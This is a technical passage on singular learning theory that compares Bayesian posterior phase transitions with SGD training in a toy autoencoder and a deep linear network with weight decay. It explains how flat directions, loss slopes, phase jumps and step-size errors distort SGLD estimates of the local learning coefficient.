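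Some of the match with 601 may be luck. The constants include only the prior's density at each polygon and leave out the volume and curvature terms. One omitted term comes from the 6-gon constraining three more parameters than the 5-gon. The Gaussian integral over each extra parameter contributes −½ log 2π to the free energy, for a total of −2.76. This almost exactly cancels the prior's +2.75 and returns the prediction to about 445. The remaining terms could move it again in either direction. They might also reconcile the halved loss with the sampled result, or the sampler's code may have used the full squared error. The published description does not settle which. *Growth and form in a toy model of superposition*, an informal account of the same work, says the figure of 601 should not be taken too literally.

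The formula gets the order of magnitude right, but sampling is needed to establish which polygon the posterior favours. This matters at n = 1,000, the size used in the training runs, because the formula's answer there depends on its inputs. With the tabulated loss and the prior's contribution, it gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon. With the halved loss, it gives 17 to 1 for the 5-gon. In the sampled posterior at that size, the 6-gon was the most common, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon.

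The prior can also affect whether a network is metastable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that a different prior can delay a Bayesian transition or remove it. In this example, halving the prior's standard deviation quadruples the penalty on large weights and moves the predicted switch from 601 to about 1,043. Doubling the standard deviation moves the switch to about 485.

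The true odds also depend on the particular dataset, because the posterior uses the loss on the examples actually drawn, whereas the formula uses the expected loss. With 1,000 examples, the sixth input contributes about 56 to the 5-gon's total squared error. That contribution has a standard deviation of about 5.5 across datasets, which is large compared with the free-energy gap of 7.4 behind the odds of 1,700 to 1. A 5-gon can also leave out whichever of the six inputs matters least in the data, which makes 5-gons more probable than the formula implies. That may be why the samples at n = 1,000 still contained a visible cluster of 5-gons, when odds of 1,700 to 1 would predict about two in 3,000. Anyone using this model to check a diagnostic should therefore compute both polygons' losses on the actual dataset.

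Even direct sampling becomes unreliable when n is large. At n = 4,000, most of the chains started in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of them reached the 6-gon. The share of 6-gons therefore depended mainly on where the chains started. The posterior at that size concentrates so tightly around each polygon that the sampler gets stuck, and its output no longer shows which polygon has more weight.

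### What training did with 1,000 examples

Chen and colleagues trained the same autoencoder with SGD on 1,000 examples, using batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005 for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. They started these runs close to a 4-gon so that the networks would pass through several high-loss solutions as the loss fell. They ran 30 seeds and plot the seven runs that changed polygon, three of which went from a variant of the 4-gon to a 5-gon. They also trained 400 networks for 5,000 epochs, starting from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

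The runs reached 5-gons, and some went on to the 5⁺-gon, but none was seen moving from a 5-gon to a 6-gon. A 5-gon trained on 1,000 examples is therefore a known case of a network in a phase the posterior disfavours, at least under the posterior that Chen and colleagues sampled. A good test of posterior preference should rank the 6-gon above it. A test that only continues the training should show no move to the 6-gon within a few thousand epochs, which would be a correct result about training.

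Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the change might still occur, with a low probability per step. The state of the sixth unit could explain the lack of change more specifically than distance or a high barrier. If the unit's arrow is short enough and its bias negative enough, the unit never turns on and its arrow never activates any other output. Every mini-batch gradient for the unit's three parameters is then exactly zero, so SGD without weight decay cannot change them, however noisy the updates to other parameters are. The network can therefore be stuck in a flat region with no barrier around it.

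The 5⁺-gon is different because its sixth unit is always on. If we hold the other weights fixed and give the sixth arrow a small length r, the loss rises by about 0.093r². The sixth unit starts to reproduce its own input, which lowers the loss, but the other five inputs leak into its output and raise the loss by more. The loss therefore has to rise as a network moves from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon, unless the network can avoid the rise by moving several arrows at once.

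A later replication supports the role of dead units. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained 200 networks from noisy 4-gons at each of several sparsity levels, for 20,000 epochs. Few became hexagons. Many had one or more dead units, and Neubauer and Assis attribute the networks' higher losses mainly to these units. A few extra runs suggested that increasing the step size from 0.005 to 0.05 would produce more hexagons. Each step used the full dataset, so sampling noise can't explain that effect.

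Their reference solution, which they call the global minimum, is a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. It is not the best solution for the original model, however. Their inputs are 0 or 1, and when a single input equals 1, the hexagon reconstructs it perfectly. On inputs spread between 0 and 1, its loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is worse than the 5-gon's. Two versions of the toy model can have different best solutions, so the rival solution needs to be computed for the data the network was trained on.

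### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis and its converse

According to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from phase A to phase B, there is also a sample size at which B overtakes A in posterior probability. This change is called the antecedent of the move.

A move that lowered the loss, the LLC and the constant term together would contradict the hypothesis, because the posterior never switches between two such phases. Chen and colleagues plotted free-energy curves for each move they saw in the autoencoder. The curves suggested an antecedent for every move except two between variants of the 4-gon. Those two were inconclusive because the curves crossed at very small n. This is modest support from one model. Grokking may be harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the generalizing solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, as Cullen and colleagues'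 account suggests, the move from memorizing to generalizing has no antecedent.

The 5-gon and 6-gon are evidence against the converse, that a network in A will move to B in training whenever the posterior switches from A to B. The posterior's switch between them is the clearest one in the model, yet the corresponding move never occurred in hundreds of training runs. Showing that another solution has lower free energy therefore doesn't establish that more training will lead to it.

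The move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon shows another difference between the two kinds of transition. According to the free energy formula, the 5⁺-gon has more posterior weight than the 5-gon once n exceeds about 1,600. Networks trained on only 1,000 examples still moved to the 5⁺-gon, which has lower loss, even though the sampled posterior at that size contained more 5-gons. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which requires the posterior to switch phases at some sample size, not necessarily the one used in training. But seeing a network leave a phase doesn't prove that the phase had less posterior weight than the one it moved to.

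### One feature of a linear network with weight decay

The linear network has three layers and no activation functions, like the networks of Ersoy and Wiesner. In their task, two features link the inputs to the outputs, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss of b/2 times the sum of the squared weights. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows that this penalty evens out the layers during training, and that the loss then splits into a separate term for each feature.

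Take the feature of strength 0.8, and let each layer give it a weight s. The network's overall response to the feature is x = s³. The error is (x − 0.8)²/2, and the penalty on the three layers is (b/2) × 3s². Written in terms of x, the feature's share of the loss is

f(x) = (x − 0.8)²/2 + (3b/2)x^(2/3)

If the network does not use the feature, x is 0 and f is 0.32. This solution is a local minimum for every positive b, because a small weight s reduces the error by about 0.8s³ but adds a penalty of 1.5bs², which is larger when s is small enough.

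Depth creates the trap. With two layers, x would be s², so the gain and the cost would both be proportional to s², and the network would learn the feature whenever b was below 0.8, without having to climb first. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) shows more generally that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer.

To find the other solutions, set the slope of f to zero:

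x − 0.8 + b x^(−1/3) = 0, or b = (0.8 − x)x^(1/3)

As x increases from 0 to 0.8, the right side rises from zero to a peak at x = 0.2, where b = 0.6 × 0.2^(1/3) ≈ 0.351, then falls back to zero. With a stronger penalty there is no solution, and the network cannot keep the feature. With a weaker penalty there are two solutions. The smaller x is the top of the ridge, and the larger x is the learned feature.

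The learned feature and the zero solution have equal loss when f(x) = f(0), which means

x²/2 − 0.8x + (3b/2)x^(2/3) = 0

Substituting b = (0.8 − x)x^(1/3) and dividing by x leaves

x/2 − 0.8 + 1.5(0.8 − x) = 0

so x = 0.4 and b = 0.4 × 0.4^(1/3) ≈ 0.295. The general formulas of Ladewig and colleagues give the same two values, 0.351 and 0.295, for a strength of 0.8 and three layers.

Between these two penalties the learned feature exists but has a higher loss than the zero solution. Below 0.295 it has the lower loss. One penalty from each range gives a pair of reference cases:

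| | b = 0.25 | b = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the feature ignored (x = 0) | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Loss at the top of the ridge | 0.333 (x = 0.035) | 0.348 (x = 0.093) |
| Loss with the feature learned | 0.281 (x = 0.481) | 0.340 (x = 0.343) |
| Barrier for leaving zero | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Status of the zero solution | metastable | equilibrium |

The reference distribution here is the one training would settle into with very weak noise, so the equilibrium is the solution with the lowest regularized loss. At b = 0.25, the zero solution is metastable because the learned feature's loss is 0.039 lower. At b = 0.32, the zero solution is the equilibrium and the learned feature is metastable.

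In both cases, a network that starts at zero ignores the feature, makes the same error, and can leave only by passing through higher loss. A diagnostic that classifies both as metastable detects this barrier but not whether the loss is lower on the other side. The unregularized error is misleading in the second case, because learning the feature would lower that error but raise the regularized loss that training minimizes.

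### A conflict in the published numbers

These results conflict with what Ersoy and Wiesner state about the same network. For b = 0.32 and a strength of 0.8, they put the top of the ridge at x ≈ 0.41 and the barrier at about 0.003. They also say that the solution with both features learned is the global minimum. The calculation above puts the ridge at 0.093 and the barrier at 0.028, and the solution with only the stronger feature has the lowest loss:

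| Features learned at b = 0.32 | Total regularized loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.725 |
| The stronger one only | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.722 |

At x = 0.41, the slope in the paper's own equation for the stationary points is about 0.04 instead of zero, so the conflict is not a matter of convention. The paper's first formula for the loss omits the factor of 3 for the number of layers. Taken literally, it would make learning both features the best solution at a penalty of 0.32, but the network would also be able to keep the weaker feature up to a penalty of about 1.05. In the paper's experiments, that feature disappeared at about 0.36, close to the 0.351 calculated with the factor, and the later formula for the barrier includes it.

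Sampling error in the 512 training examples probably doesn't make the claim true either. A stronger feature in the sample would raise both the penalty at which the two solutions have equal loss and the penalty at which the feature vanishes, but for three layers the first is always 84% of the second. If the feature vanishes at 0.36, the two solutions have equal loss at about 0.30, which is still below 0.32.

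The penalty used in some of the runs is also unclear. The text and the appendix give 0.32 for the runs with delayed learning, but the caption of the figure that plots them gives 0.03. At 0.03, learning the weaker feature would lower that feature's share of the loss from 0.320 to about 0.038, so a network that hadn't learned it could not be at the global minimum. The barrier would be only about 0.00002. If the penalty was 0.32, the networks that abruptly learned their second feature after about 5,500 epochs moved to a solution with a higher regularized loss.

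Noise might explain such a move. From the curvatures that Ladewig and colleagues derive, a network of this shape with hidden layers of width 10 has 18 flat directions when it has learned one feature and 34 when it has learned both. With 170 parameters, the LLCs of the regularized loss are (170 − 18)/2 = 76 and (170 − 34)/2 = 68. The two-feature solution has the higher loss but the lower LLC. In the idealized noisy process at temperature T, its free energy is lower when

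0.0196/T < 8 log(1/T)

which holds for temperatures above roughly 0.0003, if we neglect the constants. The delayed runs had a ratio of learning rate to batch size of 0.00125, but turning that ratio into a temperature requires the strength of the gradient noise, and real SGD noise is not uniform. The two-feature solution could therefore have been the equilibrium of the noisy training process without being the global minimum of the loss.

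At b = 0.25 this ambiguity is absent, because the two-feature solution has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so 0.25 is the safer setting for checking that a test can detect a metastable network. The 0.32 setting can serve as an example of equilibrium only when the noise is weak, and the escape times measured there require the same caution.

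## Estimating the local learning coefficient and varying the localization strength

Researchers estimate the LLC of a large network by using a noisy process to explore weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises. The loss rises less around a simple solution because there are many directions in which the weights can move without raising it much.

The localization strength γ controls how strongly this process is held near the trained weights. If the network is metastable, lowering γ can let the process move into a better phase, which changes the estimate. But flat directions, unfinished training and a badly chosen step size also change the estimate as γ varies, and all of them are more common.

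### The estimator

Call the trained weights w\*. The sampler draws weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²)

The effective sample size nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and γ sets the stiffness of the tether. The estimate that Lau and colleagues introduced is

estimate = nβ × (mean sampled loss − loss at w\*)

The volume of parameter space with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC, so the density of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights this density by exp(−nβε), so the excess loss of its samples follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

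The theoretically recommended setting is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ equal to n/log n, or about 145 for 1,000 samples. Lau and colleagues show that, at that temperature, the mean of nL matches the free energy of the tethered distribution in its two leading terms. It is still a conjecture that the coefficient of log n in this free energy equals the LLC, and nobody has worked out the conditions on γ that the conjecture needs.

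SGLD produces the draws. Starting at w\*, it repeats the step

change in w = (α/2) × [−nβ × gradient − γ(w − w\*)] + noise

where α is the step size, the gradient comes from a random mini-batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance α in every parameter. A sequence of such steps is called a chain. The mini-batch losses from the gradient computation also serve as the loss measurements, so each step costs about as much as a step of SGD.

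Papers define the step size differently, so copying a value from one to another can double or halve the effective step size. Carroll and colleagues also print the update with a plus sign before the loss gradient and an extra factor of ½ on γ. The plus sign must be an error in the write-up, since a sampler that climbed the loss would diverge.

### Choosing the settings

Carroll and colleagues studied two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, trained on linear regression problems. They also published their calibration, so their settings are a good worked example.

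| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Independent chains | 8 |
| Steps discarded at the start of each chain (burn-in) | 2,500 |
| Steps recorded after that | 1,500 |
| Step size α | 0.00005 |
| Effective sample size nβ | 30 |
| Localization strength γ | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 1,024 |

They chose α and nβ with a grid sweep over a few training runs and checkpoints, using shorter chains. For each nβ, they plotted the estimate against the step size. If the steps are too small, the chain ends before it has spread out, and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the chain becomes unstable. They looked for a plateau in between, where the step size hardly affects the estimate. Among the settings on the plateau, they took the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short.

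The estimates used nβ = 30, far below the theoretical value of n/log n. Each network trained on 153.6 million sequences, for which n/log n is about 8 million; a value of 30 corresponds to n of about 150. The estimates therefore describe the landscape at a much coarser tolerance than the theory assumes. Such small values of nβ are common in work on transformers, and they make the estimates more useful for comparing networks than as absolute values.

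When the loss is quadratic, a finite step size α multiplies each direction's contribution to the LLC estimate by 1/(1 − αk/4), where k = nβh + γ is the total stiffness in a direction with curvature h. The chain diverges once αk exceeds 4. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) tested this formula on the loss w², whose LLC is 0.5. With αk at 0.2 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.526 and 0.556, and the chains returned 0.528 and 0.555.

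On a real network the curvatures are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend a check from MALA, a sampler that accepts or rejects each step according to its likely numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but the acceptance probability can still be computed, say on one step in twenty, and they aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. An average below that range calls for a smaller step, because low acceptance means high numerical error, but they mistakenly advise a larger one.

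The next thing to look at is the loss trace, a plot of the sampled loss against the step number. It should rise from the starting loss and then level off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Carroll and colleagues added three numerical checks:

- The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. Values below 1.1 or 1.2 usually count as acceptable.
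- The Geweke statistic compares the first 10% of the recorded draws with the last 50%. Most of their chains failed it badly.
- The relative difference between the same two means was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22.

They disregarded the Geweke failures because the trends were tiny in practice, and they acknowledged that some checkpoints had not converged. Disregarding the failures is defensible when comparing many checkpoints under the same settings, but the error can be large even when the trend is small, as a calculation below shows.

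The loss at w\* also needs more care than it usually gets, because any error in it is multiplied by nβ in the estimate. With 5,000 samples, nβ = 587, so an error of 0.002 shifts the estimate by 1.2. This loss is worth evaluating on the full dataset.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients are known exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 such networks, with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters. The estimates followed the true values over the whole range, both at weights that solved the task by construction and at weights found by SGD. In a small ReLU network, SGLD also gave estimates that matched those from MALA, which takes more computation, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

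The settings of that validation were more favorable than those of most applications, though. The datasets had 100,000 or a million examples, so nβ was between about 8,700 and 72,000, and each chain ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, with only the last tenth used for the estimate. The known value is also the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at randomly chosen best solutions. They expect the LLC to vary little among these solutions but can't rule out that it varies more.

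The toy autoencoder gives a sterner test, because it has a nonlinearity and several competing phases. Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC of its polygons with n = 5,000, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps:

| Solution | True LLC | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are too high, by 6 to 17%. Calculating the free energy multiplies this error by log n. At n = 1,000, the 5-gon's error of 0.7 changes its free energy by 4.9, a factor of 130 in posterior weight. The 6-gon's estimate is also too high, so the errors partly cancel when the two are compared, leaving an error of a factor of about 3.4.

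Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five stochastic-gradient samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each parameter's step size to the typical size of its gradients, was the most accurate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind on transformer language models.

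Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why no theorem guarantees these results. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly, and the basic Langevin algorithm is known to diverge in that case. Short chains near a trained solution still give good answers, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining this an open theoretical problem.

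More exact values are becoming available for testing LLC estimates on small models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps. Large models have nothing comparable, and some recent work on them uses settings that are hard to justify for measuring the LLC. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a sweep of 49,588 estimates on a synthetic bracket-matching task, with the sampler restricted to parts as small as a single attention head or run on the full model. It uses nβ = 1.77, which is below n/log n for every n above 1. The full-model chains have 210 steps of size 0.000005, and the reported averages include the burn-in.

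With those numbers, a direction settles within the chain only if its curvature is above roughly 500. In every flatter direction, the weights are still spreading freely when the chain ends, so the direction adds an amount proportional to its curvature to the estimate instead of ½. The estimate is then closer to an average sharpness than to a count of directions. It may still be useful for comparing components of a network, but the accuracy found in deep linear networks is little evidence of its accuracy here.

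### Flat directions

Suppose there is only one phase, a bowl with curvature h in each direction, so that the loss is the sum of ½hw² over all directions. The sampler's distribution is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβh + γ) in each direction. The mean excess loss from one direction is ½h times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up gives

estimate = ½ × sum of nβh/(nβh + γ)

A direction with curvature h contributes about ½, the correct value, when nβh is far above γ, and almost nothing when nβh is far below γ. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ), so raising γ lowers it even when there is no second phase.

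For example, if ten directions have curvature 1 and ten have curvature 0.001, the LLC is 10. With nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the steep directions contribute 5.0 to the estimate and the flat ones 3.75, for a total of about 8.7. At γ = 1, the steep directions still contribute 4.8, but the flat ones contribute only 0.15, so the total falls to about 5.0. Someone who expected the estimate to be constant within a phase could easily mistake this drop for a sign of metastability.

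These figures assume that the chain has run long enough to settle. After t steps, the variance in each direction has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−αkt) of its final value. With α = 0.00005, a steep direction takes about 670 steps to reach most of its final variance, and a flat one at γ = 0.01 takes about 500,000. The last column below gives the average result expected from chains as long as those in the worked configuration.

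| γ | Estimate from a fully settled chain | Estimate after 2,500 discarded and 1,500 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The short chains give a nearly constant estimate between γ = 0.01 and γ = 1, but it is only half the true LLC. This false plateau appears because the chains end before the tether has any effect. In 4,000 steps of this size, noise alone moves each parameter by about 0.45, whereas a tether with γ = 0.01 would let it move about 10. The problem is hard to see in the loss trace because the slow spread along the flat directions raises the estimate by only about 0.01, or 0.2%, over the 1,500 recorded steps.

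A sweep over γ is therefore informative only if the chains are much longer than 1/(αγ) steps at the smallest γ, or if running them several times longer no longer changes the estimate. At γ = 0.01 and α = 0.00005, 1/(αγ) is two million steps, which is too many to run for most networks, so a practical sweep would start at a higher γ.

For solutions that are more degenerate than a bowl, the estimate changes with the tether strength γ in a less simple way. Cai varied γ on the loss u²v², which has an LLC of ½, with nβ = 10,000 and the tether centred slightly away from the minimum. Measured against the true minimum loss, the estimate fell from 1.73 at γ = 400 to 0.33 at γ = 25, then rose to about 0.39 and stayed there from γ = 1 to γ = 0.0004. So a single phase can produce a curve that falls, rises and then levels off below the true LLC.

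The plateau is too low because of the logarithm in this loss's volume formula. For a tether centred on the minimum, Cai derives an approximation for small γ that amounts to

estimate ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577)

This would reach 0.49 only if nβ/γ² were about 3 × 10⁴². The formula also varies slightly with γ, but the change is too small to notice over any practical range.

### A slope

The derivation of the estimator assumes that w\* is a minimum. Suppose instead that training stopped partway down a hill and that the loss near w\* falls at a constant rate, with gradient g. The sampler's distribution is again Gaussian with variance 1/γ, but its centre has moved downhill by nβg/γ. The mean loss is lower than the starting loss by nβ|g|²/γ, so

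estimate = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

With nβ = 30, a gradient of length 0.1 contributes −9 to the LLC estimate at γ = 1 and −900 at γ = 0.01. The LLC itself can't be negative, but a negative estimate may only mean that the network had not finished descending the loss, so it isn't enough to conclude that the chain has found a better phase.

A real loss eventually stops falling, so once the localization is weak enough for the chain to reach the bottom of the valley, the estimate is too low by nβ times the remaining drop in loss. The shortfall also depends on the length of the chain. With the worked configuration's settings, it would be only about 0.7 at γ = 0.01 instead of 900, and it would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

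In Cai's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the mean-based estimate, averaged over five networks, was −3,161 after the first epoch and became positive only between epochs 8 and 9. The networks had no better phase to jump to in any interesting sense. Their training loss was 0.79 after the first epoch and later fell to 0.016.

A network fully trained with weight decay can still have a nonzero gradient of the unpenalized loss, because training ends where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. Lau and colleagues sampled the loss without the penalty in their experiments with regularization. That is reasonable for a rough comparison, but it can make a test for metastability unreliable. In the linear network with a penalty of 0.25, the unpenalized loss of the network that has learned the weaker feature could still fall by 0.051. At nβ = 587, this would lower the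 estimated learning coefficient by about 30.

The network that ignores the feature is a worse case, because only the penalty creates the barrier that holds it in place. Without the penalty, the sampler can slide from there to a network that has learned the feature, and the practitioner would see an escape that would have been harder under the training loss. For a metastability test, L(w) in the sampler therefore has to include every penalty used in training.

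### A jump to another phase

Chains sometimes move to another phase. Chen and colleagues show two sets of loss traces from the toy autoencoder. In one, every chain fluctuates above the loss of the solution where it started. In the other, a chain drops below that loss partway through and stays there, because it has moved to a different polygon. Such moves happened mainly at high-loss solutions and with step sizes that were too large for them. They also explain the negative LLC estimates along some of the training runs, where Chen and colleagues had to use the same settings for every checkpoint.

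The size of the effect is easy to work out for a chain that starts in the 5-gon and moves to the 6-gon. At n = 5,000, nβ is 5,000/log 5,000 ≈ 587. The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055, which nβ turns into 12.1. A chain that spends all its recorded steps around the 6-gon has a mean loss of 8.5/587 above the 6-gon's minimum. Ignoring the tether, the estimate is then

8.5 − 12.1 ≈ −3.6

instead of 7.

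A chain that jumps late is harder to recognize. If it spends half its recorded steps in each polygon, the estimate is about 1.7, which looks like that of an unusually simple solution. With the halved loss that the paper's probability model requires, a completed jump would give about +2.5. A chain that jumps the other way, from the 6-gon to the 5-gon, gives about 19, which looks like the estimate for a very complex solution. The sign of the estimate is therefore not a reliable test for a jump, and the traces of the individual chains need inspecting.

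For their table of estimates, Chen and colleagues ran ten chains per solution and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting solution's loss. This is sensible when the aim is to measure the LLC of the phase where the chain started. In a test for metastability, the discarded chains are the ones of interest, so a report should include how many there were and when their loss dropped. The rule also fails to detect chains that move to a phase with higher loss.

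They kept most chains in place by reducing the step size, which for some 4-gons was a hundredth of the size used for the 5-gon and 6-gon. If the number of steps stays the same, a smaller step size also gives the chain less time to get out. After 10,000 steps, noise has moved each parameter by only about 0.07 at the smallest step size, compared with 0.7 at the largest. If a chain with such small steps doesn't jump, that is weak evidence that the barrier is high.

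Stronger localization can also keep a sampling chain from jumping to another solution, and we can estimate the strength needed if we know what that solution is. Based on the vector lengths and biases of the two polygons, the squared distance from a 5-gon with a suitable sixth bias to the nearest 6-gon is about 3.1. The localization penalty is γ/2 times this distance, or 0.16 at the γ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, which is negligible next to the gain of 12.1 from moving to the 6-gon. Canceling that gain would take a γ of about 8. This would suppress only directions with curvature below about 0.013, so in this model stronger localization could prevent the jump without distorting the estimate much.

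A real jump is stronger evidence than anything else in the sweep, because it produces the weights of a rival phase. It shows that a phase with lower loss exists and that the sampler's noise can move the weights to it. It doesn't show that the posterior for the full dataset puts more probability on that phase, since the sampler runs at its own temperature and changing the temperature can change which phase is more probable. It also doesn't show that SGD would make the same move, because SGLD's noise is equally strong in every direction and SGD's is not.

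### Telling the patterns apart

Changing nβ and γ together helps to separate flat directions from slopes. In the formula for a bowl, the estimate depends only on γ/nβ, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. On a constant slope, doubling both doubles the negative estimate. When the sampler jumps across a barrier, the estimate doesn't reliably follow either pattern, because a higher nβ makes barriers harder to cross and also favors lower loss more strongly.

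| Cause | Estimate as γ falls | Loss traces | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat directions | Rises smoothly and stays positive | Climb slowly above the starting loss | Double nβ and γ together with long chains; the estimate should hardly change |
| Slope | Falls smoothly, often below zero | All chains fall from the first step | Run gradient descent on the full dataset from the checkpoint; nβ times the drop in loss should explain the shortfall |
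| Jump to another phase | Changes abruptly, and chains disagree | Level at first, then a sudden shift at a different time in each chain | Run noise-free descent from weights saved before and after the shift; the two should end with different losses and different behaviour |
| Step size too large | Too high at every γ, or infinite | Level off too high, or blow up | Halve the step size and double the number of steps; the estimate should fall and the acceptance probability rise |
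| Chain too short | Hardly changes at small γ | Almost level, with a slight upward drift | Run the chains four times longer; the estimate should rise |

The causes can occur together. A large step size can trigger a jump, as in the toy autoencoder, and a chain on a slope may slide into a valley with many flat directions. It makes sense to fix the step size first, then rule out a slope, and only then interpret the sweep. A reasonable start for the sweep is five or six values of γ, spaced by factors of 3 to 10, with at least eight chains at each. One or two chains are too few to distinguish a single jump from a change in the estimate.

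The descent check for a jump needs some measure of behaviour besides the loss. In the autoencoder, this can be the number of corners of the polygon. In a larger network, it could be held-out accuracy, accuracy on particular kinds of input, or which features the network has learned. If both descents end at the same loss with the same behaviour, the drop was probably a slide within one valley.

### Measuring the spread of the loss instead of its mean

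Slopes and jumps distort the estimate because it compares the sampled losses with the loss at w\*. A second estimator avoids the comparison. The gamma distribution of the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so

estimate = (nβ)² × variance of the sampled loss

Toru Imai proposed this variance-based estimate in 2019. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the estimate needs no reference loss. It also can't be negative. Its weakness is mini-batch noise, which averages out in the mean loss but adds to the variance, and the formula multiplies that added variance by (nβ)².

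Cai's method, SIVE, estimates the variance caused by the choice of mini-batch and subtracts it from the total variance. At each recorded point of the chain, it evaluates the loss on several fresh mini-batches. Because the weights are the same, these losses can differ only through the choice of batch. On the loss w² with artificial noise, where the true LLC is 0.5, the correction lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. The difference of 6.25 matches the calculated effect of the noise.

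The correction was large on real networks too. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 epochs and ran five chains at each checkpoint. At epoch 40, evaluation noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance, and correcting for it reduced the average estimate from 801 to 180. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw estimate fell in all five networks, but the corrected estimate rose in all five, from 180 to 228 on average.

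Cai stresses that the estimate depends strongly on the tether, so that turning point does not establish a change of phase. At epoch 40, the estimate rose from 65 to 840 as the permitted distance from w\* grew eightfold (a 64-fold reduction in γ). Over the same range, noise fell from 88.2% to 62.5% of the raw variance, so the 77.5% figure applies to only one choice of tether. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and tether, but in only 3 of 20 after Cai subtracted the part of the loss variation that a constant slope would explain.

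On a constant slope, the variance-based estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, the exact opposite of the mean-based estimate, so the two are more useful together than either is alone. If they agree, a slope is unlikely to be the main influence. If the mean-based estimate is strongly negative while the variance-based one is large and positive, a slope is the first thing to suspect. After the first epoch on MNIST, the mean-based estimate was −3,161 and the variance-based one was +1,385.

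The variance-based estimate reveals some jumps but misses others. If a chain spent half its time in the 5-gon and half in the 6-gon, the estimate would be about 36, far above the LLC of either polygon, so the jump would be noticeable. But if the chain moves to the 6-gon during burn-in and stays there, the estimate is 8.5, which is a correct LLC for the wrong phase and gives no sign of the jump. Only the mean-based estimate, which is −3.6, reveals it.

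This drawback can be avoided on small datasets by evaluating the full training set. Cai used 512 batches of 64 images at every recorded point, or 32,768 images, and the MNIST training set has only 60,000. Evaluating all of them would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no evaluation noise to subtract. SIVE makes more sense for datasets that are too large to evaluate in full.

### When the chain stays where it started

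If the chains are long enough, the step size is right, there is no slope, and the estimate changes with γ only as flat directions would make it change, then the sampler stayed in one phase at every γ in the sweep. This means the sampler could not easily reach a better phase at this temperature in this number of steps.

The chain can often reach less of weight space than its total displacement suggests. In the worked configuration, each of the 2.65 million parameters can move by about 0.45, which adds up to a distance of about 730 in weight space. But a rival phase lies in one particular direction, and the noise moves the chain by only about 0.45 along any single direction. For comparison, the nearest 6-gon is about 1.8 away from the 5-gon in a model with just 18 parameters.

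The toy autoencoder also shows why a chain staying in a phase is not evidence that the posterior favours that phase. With 1,000 training examples, the sampled posterior favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon. A chain that stays in the 5-gon gives an LLC estimate near 7, lower than the estimate of about 8.5 from a chain that stays in the 6-gon. Sweeping the localization strength would show no problem at either one. The posterior favours the 6-gon because its loss is lower, and an estimate made at the 5-gon doesn't take the 6-gon's loss into account.

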